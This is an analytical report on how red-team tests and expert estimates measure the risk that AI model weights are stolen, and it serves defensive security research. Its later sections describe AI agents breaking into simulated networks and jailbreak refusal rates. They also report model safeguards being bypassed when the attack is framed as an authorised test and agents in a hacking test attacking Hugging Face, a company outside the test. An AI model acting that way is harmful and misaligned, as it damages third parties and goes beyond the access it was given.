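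Contacts inside the target can also help a test team by accident. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) requires the control team to keep track of what the defenders are doing. The testers meet the control team at least once a week and ideally every day, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025). A careless remark at one of these meetings could warn the testers that the defenders are close to catching them. A thief would have to learn this another way, such as by reading the security staff's email, as CISA's team did.

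Some rules only remove an advantage that defenders would not have against a real attacker. Under the software company GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement*, defenders agree not to watch the red team's own laptops and private chat channels, because a real attacker's plans would not be on the company's systems. The same rules require the team to pause a covert operation when someone asks through an official channel whether the activity is a test. Depending on the plan, the team may then resume in secret, give up the affected machines or stop.

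### Limits that a thief would ignore

The ECB tells banks to prohibit certain actions in their contracts with test teams, including bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees, destroying equipment without authorisation, and attacking systems outside the agreed scope. Bank tests therefore provide no direct evidence about how often bribery or extortion would work.

GitLab's team doesn't target employees' homes, personal email or social media accounts, and it doesn't call or text their private phones without permission. It attacks a company laptop only if the employee who uses it volunteers it. Volunteers have thought about being attacked, so they may be more careful than their colleagues, and these tests may understate the risk.

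Systems that belong to other companies are harder to include in a test, because the client often can't give permission to attack them. GitLab's team may use some supply-chain attacks, such as slipping malicious code into a project, but it often needs the owner's consent before testing a supplier's system. GAO found that one weapon system ran partly on a contractor's corporate network, which the testers could not attack. In another test, security concerns kept the team from using classified networks as a route to the weapon. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts.

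The same problem affects cloud computing. In its review for fiscal year 2021, DOT&E reported that the Pentagon was storing highly sensitive, classified data with commercial cloud companies under contracts that did not let the Pentagon independently test the companies' infrastructure. An AI developer that rents its servers may face the same restriction. A test could then find mistakes in how the developer uses the cloud, but not flaws in the cloud company's own defences.

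Time is the most common limit. One of the teams in GAO's review of weapon systems had only 41 hours. A team in a hurry looks for the easiest way in and doesn't explore the others. In fiscal year 2015, Pacific Command approved year-round attacks by a DOT&E-supported team to make the simulated enemy more realistic. By 2021 DOT&E was funding long-running operations at six commands, but it had so few planners and operators that it called the work more "part-time" than persistent.

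### How close do military teams come to a state?

In 2021 DOT&E compared what intelligence agencies knew about advanced attackers with what the Pentagon's red teams could imitate. The teams' most common gap was too little time on the network. DOT&E also listed limited tools, weaker techniques, "unrealistic rules of engagement" and the lack of a coherent plan for a whole campaign. It concluded that the teams could not routinely imitate a sophisticated attack by a state of comparable strength.

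In exercises, commanders seldom let a red team cause the damage a real enemy would, because this could disrupt the rest of the training. DOT&E thought these limits gave troops and their leaders false confidence.

DOT&E had already described a widening gap between its red teams and hostile states in fiscal year 2019. These statements support its requests for more money, so it has a reason to emphasise the gap. But the gap is plausible anyway, because a team that attacks for two weeks has far less time than a state.

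DOT&E has since lost staff. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the Defense Secretary cut nearly 100 civilian posts, and GAO found that the reductions since May 2025 limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. The cuts may leave fewer people to check whether a test was realistic, but they don't directly weaken the red teams, which belong to the armed services.

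### When the guards know the plan

Defenders can also spoil a test. The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapon components and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, its guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, and the site's manager became suspicious.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. The inspectors watched the simulations and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

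An executive at Wackenhut, the guards' employer, denied any wrongdoing. In The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*, he complained that nobody would have objected if the guards had lost. He was probably right about that, since the inquiry began because the win was surprising. But that is a reason to investigate the losses too, and it doesn't make the win more reliable.

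The DOE Office of Inspector General interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target and whether to expect a diversion. Guards had also used tape, mud or Vaseline to cover the sensors that register simulated gunshots. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the target and the exact number of attackers about three weeks in advance.

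The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to support or refute them, and two employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything. The evidence for the 2003 leak is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a pattern of leaks lasting almost two decades. Wackenhut did have a motive, because its fee depended on an evaluation of its performance, and an opportunity, because its staff helped plan the tests in which its own guards took part.

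A real intrusion later exposed weaknesses at the same site. On 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences around Y-12's uranium store before any guard saw them, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. The Energy Department sent inspectors to test the guards. The Office's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* says that one inspector found a copy of a security knowledge test in a guard official's patrol vehicle. The test and its answers had reached numerous guards and their superiors in advance. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that the inspector general did not believe the explanation that this was due to inattention.

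In a case separate from Oak Ridge, examiners gave the unit that protects the Energy Secretary advance notice of its tests in 2011 and 2012 and drilled its members on the correct answers, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *More fudging on Energy Department guard force tests*.

When guards know a test is coming, fewer break-ins succeed and the site looks safer than it is, even if the guards haven't seen the whole plan. Guards in the NRC's mock attacks know about the exercise, so they are probably more alert than on an ordinary night. The 3 percent rate of ineffective defence may therefore understate the rate in a surprise raid.

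### What an assumed breach measures

A theft from outside requires the attacker to get in and then to reach the weights. An assumed breach measures only the second part. The chance of the whole theft is:

chance of getting in × chance of reaching the weights once inside

Suppose a client gives ten teams a foothold and eight of them reach the protected asset. If outsiders get a similar foothold 30 percent of the time, the whole attack has a 24 percent chance of success, which would be a 2 on RAND's scale. If they get one 90 percent of the time, the chance is 72 percent, or a 4. Because the teams were given their foothold, their results provide no information about how often outsiders would get one.

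The multiplication is only approximate. Companies that are easy to enter are probably also easy to move around in, which would make the true chance of theft somewhat higher. The chance also depends on where the team starts, because the route to the weights is much shorter from a system administrator's laptop than from a public web server.

A test that assumes a breach, with the team starting inside the network, loses little information where outsiders nearly always get in. Based on years of its assessments, DOT&E considers it reasonable to assume that adversaries have already breached the Pentagon's networks. An assumed breach is also a fair way to imitate an insider, as long as the team starts with no more access than a real employee would have. But for a remote gang attacking a well-defended AI developer, getting in may be the hardest part, and an assumed breach doesn't test it.

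Bank tests can mix the two kinds of evidence when the bank gives the attackers help, known as a leg-up. The ECB's guidance allows this only when the attackers can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. Each leg-up therefore marks a step that the attackers failed to complete in the time available. The bank has to log each leg-up, but a public summary leaves out the failure if it reports only how far the attackers got.

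### If a small team succeeds, would a stronger attacker?

Each of RAND's attacker classes includes the abilities of those below it, so an OC3 team's success suggests that an OC4 operation would also succeed, as long as the team used only abilities and information that the OC4 attacker would have. For example, some testers in GAO's review looked up default passwords on the internet, which any state or gang could do.

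The inference breaks when the team's success depended on a privilege, such as the truce in CISA's 2024 case.

It is harder to judge whether briefing testers makes them stronger than real attackers. According to GAO, test organisations and the NSA dismissed the weapon programme officials' complaints about how much the testers had been told. They replied that real adversaries aren't limited by the testers' deadlines or budgets, and that the extra information helps a team imitate moderate to advanced threats. The dispute over California's voting machines was about a similar question.

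The NSA's reply is sound, but it means that two briefed testers who take control in a day represent a larger group that spent months gathering the same information. Their success doesn't show that two outsiders could do the same in a day. If the briefing was fair because real enemies are powerful, the test can't also show that almost anyone could have done it.

A stronger attacker may also have more to lose, and so be less willing to attack. Even if a test correctly shows that a state could enter a data centre, the state might choose not to risk a diplomatic crisis.

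### Does a failed test show that a target is safe?

A failed short test is weak evidence that a target is secure, because short tests usually fail even against vulnerable targets. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a company in any two weeks. A two-week test would fail 95 percent of the time, but an attacker who kept trying for a year would succeed about 74 percent of the time. At a safer company, where the chance is 1 percent in any two weeks, the attacker would succeed within a year about 23 percent of the time.

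If a company is equally likely to be either kind before the test, one failed attempt raises the probability that it is the safer kind only from 50 to 51 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take 54 failures in a row, or about two years of continuous testing.

The calculation assumes that each fortnight is an independent attempt. If a company has no weakness that the attacker can exploit, repeating the same attempts will not help, so the true chance over a year may be lower. But a patient attacker learns about the target and can wait for a new software flaw or a careless new employee. GAO cites a DOT&E observation that longer tests generally find more vulnerabilities.

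The Pentagon's results show that a weak red team's failure can be misleading. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported that some military programmes and networks had withstood red teams imitating attackers with limited abilities for the first time. But during major exercises, attacks imitating an advanced state still put commands' critical missions at risk.

A test team's failure is stronger evidence of security when the team had generous help, even though the same help makes a success less convincing. A team that fails despite a briefing, a foothold and no fear of arrest would probably have failed without those advantages. In CISA's 2024 exercise, the team never found a path to the operational technology, even after the truce. This is better evidence of security than a failed two-week attack from the internet, although a state could have kept trying for much longer.

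## How well do experts predict whether an attack will succeed?

RAND's ratings are experts' estimates, so they could be wrong. Researchers in Sweden compared experts' estimates with the results of attacks in an international cyber defence exercise. The specialists they surveyed expected about 80 percent of one kind of attack to succeed, but only 33 percent did.

The specialists may have been roughly right if they counted several attempts as one attack.

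### What fifteen specialists expected

For *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (2012), Holm, Sommestad and colleagues surveyed participants in Baltic Cyber Shield, an exercise run from a cyber defence centre in Tallinn. A red team of 16 attacked six teams of defenders, whose networks imitated those of critical infrastructure. Most participants were computer security specialists from governments, armed forces, companies and universities in northern Europe.

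The survey was about remote code execution, in which an attacker uses a software flaw to run a program on someone else's machine over a network. Fifteen people completed it before the exercise began. They rated their own expertise at 3.3 out of 5 on average, and one claimed no expertise.

Each person estimated the chance of success in eight scenarios. In all of them, the attacker could connect to the target and had an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw. The scenarios varied in how severe the flaw was, whether the attacker was an authorised user of the targeted service, and whether the machine had non-executable memory, a common protection that makes it harder to run code inserted as data.

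| Attacker and flaw | Average estimate with the protection | Average estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised user, high-severity flaw | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Authorised user, medium-severity flaw | 74.6% | 65.7% |
| Outsider, high-severity flaw | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| Outsider, medium-severity flaw | 42.9% | 43.7% |

The specialists' estimates were about 28 percentage points higher when the attacker was an authorised user, and about 7 points higher when the flaw was more severe. In three of the four rows, they thought an attack more likely to succeed against a protected machine than an unprotected one, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Holm and colleagues suggest that the specialists expected attackers to adjust their exploits to get around the protection. That would explain why the protection made no difference, but not why it would help the attacker.

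### What the attackers achieved

Holm and colleagues could check only one of the eight scenarios, in which an authorised user exploits a high-severity flaw on a machine without the protection. They studied seven systems in the part of each network that the attackers could reach directly. They left out one defending team, which had misunderstood the scoring and blocked all traffic to those systems.

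To count the attempts, the researchers recorded the network traffic and ran it through intrusion detection software, which raised about three million alarms. About 19,000 of these came from the attackers' own machines and matched known forms of code execution. One exploit often sets off several alarms, so the researchers merged alarms that involved the same attacker, machine and service within 30 seconds, which left 169 attempts. They counted successes from the red team's screenshots and the notes of observers who sat with the team.

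| System | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| External firewall | 9 | 7 | 77.8% |
| Name and time server | 18 | 1 | 5.6% |
| Email | 23 | 8 | 34.8% |
| Customer portal | 16 | 9 | 56.3% |
| Public website | 40 | 17 | 42.5% |
| Historian (stores process data) | 42 | 9 | 21.4% |
| News | 21 | 5 | 23.8% |
| All systems | 169 | 56 | 33.1% |

The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the specialists' answers, and it predicted an 80.5 percent success rate for this scenario. That is 47 points above the actual rate, and higher than the rate for any single system. On RAND's scale, the prediction would be a 5 and the actual rate a 2.

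All fifteen specialists guessed too high. Their estimates for this scenario ranged from 50 to 99 percent, all well above the overall rate. They were also fairly confident, rating their certainty 3.6 out of 5 on average.

### Was the prediction really so far off?

The survey didn't define an attack precisely. The researchers counted each run of an exploit separately, but some specialists may have pictured an attacker who keeps adjusting an exploit until it works. If each attempt had an independent 33 percent chance of succeeding, at least one of four attempts would succeed about 80 percent of the time, which is almost exactly what the specialists predicted.

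Holm and colleagues note that if an attack means a whole series of attempts, the success rate was 100 percent, because the red team compromised every system at least once. This is too generous to the specialists, because each of the five remaining teams presumably ran its own copy of the seven systems, for 35 machines in total. The red team got into the name and time server only once, so at least four of its five copies were never compromised. Depending on how the other successes were spread across the copies, the attackers compromised between 7 and 31 of the 35 machines, or 20 to 89 percent, a range that includes the specialists' estimate of 80 percent.

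The prediction also assumed that the attackers were authorised users of the services they attacked, but some were not. For outsiders, the model predicted 52 percent. The fairest prediction for the actual mix of attacks is therefore between 52 and 80 percent, and even 52 percent is 19 points too high.

The count of attempts is also uncertain. The researchers ignored attacks launched from machines the red team had already taken over, and the software could only recognise attacks that matched its signatures. Missed attempts would make the observed success rate too high, while false alarms or unrecorded successes would make it too low. The undercount of successes would have to be very large to close the gap, since an 80 percent success rate would mean 135 successes in 169 attempts, and the logs contain 56.

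This study shows how much a vague definition of success can matter when experts agree on a number. RAND defined success for its experts in more detail. Feasibility ratings also cover one operation lasting days to years, which is closer to a series of attempts than to a single run of an exploit, so it would be wrong to take three points off every rating because of this study.

### Do experienced experts predict better?

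The most accurate of the fifteen specialists estimated 50 percent. This person had worked in computer security for 13 years and rated their own expertise at 3 out of 5. Many of the others looked better qualified on these measures.

A larger study by the same research group suggests that this result was not due to chance. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) used four surveys on different areas of computer security, with 271 participants in total. It compared three possible signs of a good expert with calibration, meaning how well a person's estimates matched what was later observed. Neither experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated significantly with calibration, though people who thought they knew more than others tended to have more experience.

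Agreement with other experts was a better sign of accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.41. That accounts for only about a sixth of the differences in accuracy, so agreement can help in choosing between experts but doesn't guarantee that the majority is right. In the exercise, the specialists agreed more closely on the scenario that the researchers could check than on any of the four involving outsiders, but they were still far off.

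These results partly support RAND's decision to look for the centre of expert opinion. They are weaker support for trusting a score because senior people produced it. Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they have seen a proposed answer first, as RAND's experts had.

### How much effort does a break-in take?

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden measured attacks directly instead of asking experts to predict them. They asked students to break into a working computer system and recorded how much effort it took.

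*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot experiment. The researchers planned for 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. The target was 22 Unix workstations that shared one file server, and other people kept using them as normal. The attackers had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The researchers planted no flaws in the system, and its administrator rarely checked for intruders.

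Engineers describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. Olovsson and colleagues at Chalmers argued that time alone can't measure security, because a system may go a year without failing simply because nobody attacked it. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which would combine time, skill, experience and money. A system's security would then be its chance of surviving a given amount of effort. Unlike ordinary penetration testers, they wanted data for predicting how a system would fare in use.

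After further experiments, Jonsson and Olovsson proposed in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) that an attack goes through three phases.

1. **Learning.** The attackers are still getting to know the system and seldom succeed. A breach at this stage is mostly luck, according to the companion paper *Security intrusion process* (1997).
2. **Standard attacks.** The attackers use known methods, and their chance of success is much higher.
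3. **Innovative attacks.** The attackers have to invent new methods, and their chance of success falls again.

During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of a breach in the next hour stays the same however long the attacker has gone without one. If a breach takes m hours of work on average, the chance of at least one breach in t hours is:

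1 − e^(−t/m)

If a breach takes 230 hours on average, an attacker who works for 24 hours, or three eight-hour days, has a 10 percent chance of success. The chance rises to 50 percent after 160 hours and 75 percent after 320. On RAND's scale, the same attacker facing the same system would score a 1 after 24 hours, a 3 after 160 and a 4 after 320.

The other two phases limit where this formula applies. A test lasting only days may end while the team is still learning, which can make a system look safer than it is. In a long operation against a well-defended target, the team may run out of standard methods, after which its chance of success grows more slowly than the formula predicts. Converting a small chance per fortnight into a large chance per year therefore works best for a target that still has ordinary weaknesses.

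The experiments have other limits as evidence about weight theft. The attackers in the pilot began with valid accounts, so they were closer to insiders than to remote attackers. They could count many kinds of breach as a success, so the time between breaches doesn't show how long it would take to reach one protected file. The researchers also relied partly on the students' own reports of their work.

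Programmes at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also ran more than a dozen laboratory experiments with live red teams, according to abstracts collected by the website Sciweavers. In 2000, Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed measuring security by "adversary work factor", the effort an attacker needs to reach a goal. dblp's *NSPW 2000* lists their paper under that year's New Security Paradigms Workshop.

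Work factor would suit RAND's attacker classes well, because each class is defined by how much effort an attacker can spend. If copying a set of weights took 2,000 hours of skilled work, ten people could finish within several months, but a lone professional with several weeks would run out of time. A break-in rate can't show this difference unless teams of both sizes attack the same target.

### Eight successes in 1,223 attempts

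Skill can matter as much as time. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) tested how well exploits work when nobody adapts them to the target. They used an automated scanner to find vulnerabilities, chose matching exploits, and ran each one according to a fixed plan.

In Holm and Sommestad's study, only 8 of 1,223 attempts succeeded (0.65 percent), all using the same exploit. They concluded that attacks on servers are still too complicated for novices who can't adjust their tools. The exercise red team's success rate was 33 percent, about fifty times as high. The two studies had different targets, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

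More attempts would not necessarily have helped a novice, because only one exploit ever worked. A machine without the flaw it used might have withstood any number of attempts with the others. If each attempt instead had an independent 0.65 percent chance of working, about 106 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

The 2017 result covers only attacks that use ready-made exploits against servers. An amateur could also try a default password or a phishing email, which take less technical skill. AI tools that can adapt an exploit for a novice could make the result out of date.

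### What averaging can't correct

Averaging many estimates cancels out errors in different directions but leaves any error that everyone shares. In the checked scenario, the specialists' estimates had a standard deviation of 14.5 points. If their errors had been independent and centred on the truth, the average of fifteen estimates would usually have been within about 7 points of the true value. The average was 48 points too high, so most of the error was shared, and asking more people with the same assumptions would not have removed it.

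Holm and colleagues recommend giving more weight to experts who have proved accurate. In Cooke's classical method, an established way to do this, researchers first ask experts questions with known answers, then weight their other estimates by how well they did. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* used this method to combine expert estimates for 24 scenarios, 16 of them attacks on servers and 8 on users' machines. RAND's published procedure does not test and weight experts this way. Weighting would have helped only a little with the survey from the exercise, because even the best estimate was 17 points too high.

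Model weights are stolen too rarely to score experts' predictions of theft directly. *Experiences from Using Indicators to Validate Expert Judgments in Security Risk Analysis* (2012) describes how analysts checked estimates of likelihood against indicators, which are measurable signs related to the event. Experts who estimate how likely someone is to steal an AI developer's weights through social engineering could similarly predict how many employees will type their passwords into a fake login page in the next test. A very bad prediction would be a reason to doubt their estimate, though a good one would not prove it right.

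The exercise tested only one type of attack, so it can't show whether experts make larger errors for some types than for others. The specialists gave one estimate for a group of systems, but attack success rates within the group ranged from 6 to 78 percent, even though all the systems had high-severity flaws and none had non-executable memory. That estimate was a poor guide to individual systems, and a rating for the average technology company may be just as poor a guide to a particular AI developer.

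Experts probably predict the success of bribery and armed break-ins less accurately than that of software attacks. A security specialist can try an exploit and see within minutes whether it works, but few people have seen enough attempts to bribe an engineer or storm a data centre to learn from their wrong predictions. RAND's experts also disagreed widely about such attacks, so their average estimate is least reliable for these attacks, which are also the least tested.

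## Have AI agents changed what a small team can break into?

RAND published its ratings in 2024, when even the best AI models could barely complete hacking exercises for beginners. Developers have since built AI agents, which run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. If an agent can supply the skill, an amateur (OC1) or a lone professional (OC2) might manage attacks that used to take a criminal syndicate (OC3).

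The best-supported change is that AI agents have made each break-in attempt cheaper. Success rates have also risen quickly, but mostly on simulated networks with nobody defending them. The newest models can carry out some attacks that used to need expert researchers, though the clearest test of this was run with the models' safeguards against misuse switched off.

### Agents and professionals on the same network

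The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines, each starting with a student's account. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only what the agents found in their first ten hours.

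The best agent was ARTEMIS, which the researchers had built. Its supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel, and a separate step checks each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. One version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and nine of its 11 reports were valid. The scoring gave more points for flaws that were harder to find and exploit. By number of valid flaws alone, this version would have come third, because two professionals each found 13.

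Lin and colleagues also give a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, compared with $60 for a professional, but that was for a different version from the one that finished second. The $18 version finished behind five of the professionals, and only six of its 11 reports were valid. The runner-up cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, the cost per valid flaw comes to roughly $30 for the cheaper version, $66 for the runner-up and $87 for the average professional.

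False reports of success matter less to a thief than to a client paying for a penetration test. ARTEMIS once reported that default passwords had worked, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. A thief would discover the mistake at the next step, although each wasted attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

The agents and the professionals missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required clicking through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS could not do well. No professional managed to exploit an old server, because modern browsers would not load its login page, but both versions of ARTEMIS broke into it. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. A professional who tells an agent where to look would probably do better than either alone.

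The study doesn't show whether an agent could reach a protected asset unnoticed, because the university's IT staff knew about the penetration test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

### Do attempts succeed more often?

A small team can run the same agent many times, so the agent's consistency matters. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tested four models 100 times each against one server with three deliberately weak services.

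Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. All 39 of Claude's failures were runs cut short by outages at Anthropic. Qwen mostly failed by marking the attack as finished too early, which its user could fix by starting again. At Qwen's success rate of 25 percent per run, four independent runs would give a 68 percent chance of at least one full success, and ten would give 94 percent.

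Qwen ran on local hardware, so no AI company could block or monitor what it did. But the target was very easy. One service had a weak password, another let anyone log in, and the instructions told the models which tools to use. The results show that an amateur's agent can reliably exploit basic mistakes, but they don't show that it can break into a reasonably well-run company.

AI agents used to fail at attacks that spanned many machines. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Claude Sonnet 4 reached a key asset in three of the networks when it typed its own commands. It did so in 37 when it used the Incalmo system, which lets the model plan in broad steps and leaves the details to specialised programs.

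Much of the improvement therefore came from the software around the model. The researchers have published it for anyone to use, so an amateur would not have to build it. However, the researchers designed the networks as well as the system, and all the attacks relied on known flaws.

The models themselves have also improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

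A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. That difference could be luck, because if both versions had a 45 percent chance of success on each attempt, they would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time over ten attempts each. But the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

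Neither network had active defenders or security software, so both were easier targets than the SL1 company RAND assumed. The models also began with access to the network, as in an assumed breach, and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A lone professional with several weeks already has time for 20 hours of work, so the result matters most for an amateur who lacks the expertise.

Models' hacking ability is improving so quickly that any fixed rating can become outdated. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold in two years. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own index of hacking ability, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend.

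### A hardened network with no planted way in

AISI's newest test, Zero Energy, is much harder. AISI and outside experts spent five months building and securing it to simulate a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for an attacker to find. Two OpenAI models still broke in on every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

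*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate Windows networks for the company's corporate, management and research systems. Internal traffic was signed or encrypted, administrators had a dedicated workstation, and security software protected individual machines. The models started without login details and had to recover the password hash of the research network's main administrator.

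| Simulated network | Model | Full successes | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None active |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | None active |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None active |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None active |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Security software, but nobody responding |
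| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Security software, but nobody responding |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Security software, but nobody responding |

AISI reports that, besides combining known methods, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. This is the best evidence that agents let small teams carry out attacks they couldn't before, since few amateurs or lone professionals could do such research themselves.

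The perfect scores come from a single network, so they show how reliably the models could repeat one break-in, not how many companies they could enter. AISI had accidentally made the test easier. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, a position AISI describes as "assumed compromise". AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.

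The lack of human defenders is probably the most important limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, while the water utility in CISA's 2026 exercise isolated each compromised machine within 20 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

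A little evidence comes from a monitored system. When AISI used AI agents to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, its more advanced monitoring flagged repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials. The methods that involved more human work also gave clearer results, which again suggests that a person working with an agent is more effective than an agent alone.

Results on real products are more mixed than those on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 to 17 percent at each level. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

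RAND's experts gave an amateur at most a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day. Astra's results suggest that this estimate is too low for an amateur with unrestricted use of such a model, at least for some products. But a given AI developer may not use any of those products, and a flaw in one it does use may not bring an attacker closer to the weights.

### Who can use the strongest models?

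AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer can't do. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of its own models, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one answer. But a long attack needs many answers, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

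Earlier safeguards were easy to get around. In the university study, two other agents refused the task, but the same underlying models did it when run through ARTEMIS. None of Erdem's 400 runs ended in a refusal when the prompt presented the attack as an authorised test. A competent professional may therefore get useful help from a commercial model even if an amateur who asks bluntly does not.

Safeguards will matter less if similar models become available with open weights, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. AISI says this may happen in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. A thief who stole the weights of a model like Astra could also run it without those controls and use it to attack another company.

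### What does an attempt cost?

The evidence on cost is clearer, because cost depends much less on how well the target was defended. Each of Incalmo's successes took less than an hour and cost at most $15 in model fees. The median cost on Zero Energy was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some press reports give much lower figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, such as just over five hours in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) and about $50 in Fakti.bg's account. These probably describe its fastest run.

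All these prices fit within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur (OC1) attacker, which would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours. At a professional tester's rate of $60 an hour, that would cost $1,200, which is more than the OC1 budget.

An attack requires more than money for model fees. In all the simulations, someone else had set up the agent and given it a network to attack. A thief would also need to get initial access, hide the attack's origin and find somewhere to send terabytes of weights.

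Being able to make many attempts also helps some attackers more than others. A criminal who will steal from any company can send agents against hundreds of them and profit from the few that are badly defended. A thief who wants one developer's weights can attack only that developer, and every failed attempt may alert its defenders. This fits the judgement in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations but unlikely to change their goals.

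### Break-ins at real organisations

Agents have already broken into at least one real company during a test that was not supposed to involve it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research non-profit that investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI says that Astra, the model that later solved Zero Energy, was not involved.

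The incident involved a working company, Hugging Face, so it avoids the objection that the simulations used laboratory networks. It can't be used to estimate a break-in rate, because failed attempts on other companies might never have become public. It also doesn't show what a small criminal team could do, since OpenAI supplied the models and the computing power.

Criminals and states may be making similar attempts. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a better phishing email to an agent that ran the whole operation, so these cases don't show that agents made the attackers more successful.

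The Hugging Face attack also fits poorly into RAND's attacker classes. Seven hundred attackers would far outnumber the 100 people in an OC4 operation, but copies of an agent cost much less than staff and tend to miss the same things. In RAND's classes, people, skill and money increase together. With agents, an attacker can have an OC1 budget and an OC3 team's technical skill on some tasks, but be no more able than before to bribe an employee or enter a data centre.

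## What tests have been run on AI developers, and what would a good one require?

AISI designed its Zero Energy network to imitate a company that does sensitive research. Much less is public about attempts to break into real companies that hold valuable weights. The best-known accounts come from a guided visit to a data centre, a former employee's recollections and a developer's description of its own defences.

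RAND and Sella Nevo, the lead researcher of its 2024 study, say that a more informative test would have a skilled outside team try to reach the weights themselves, with help to make up for the resources a stronger attacker would have. Nevo adds that the team should have a reason to avoid detection.

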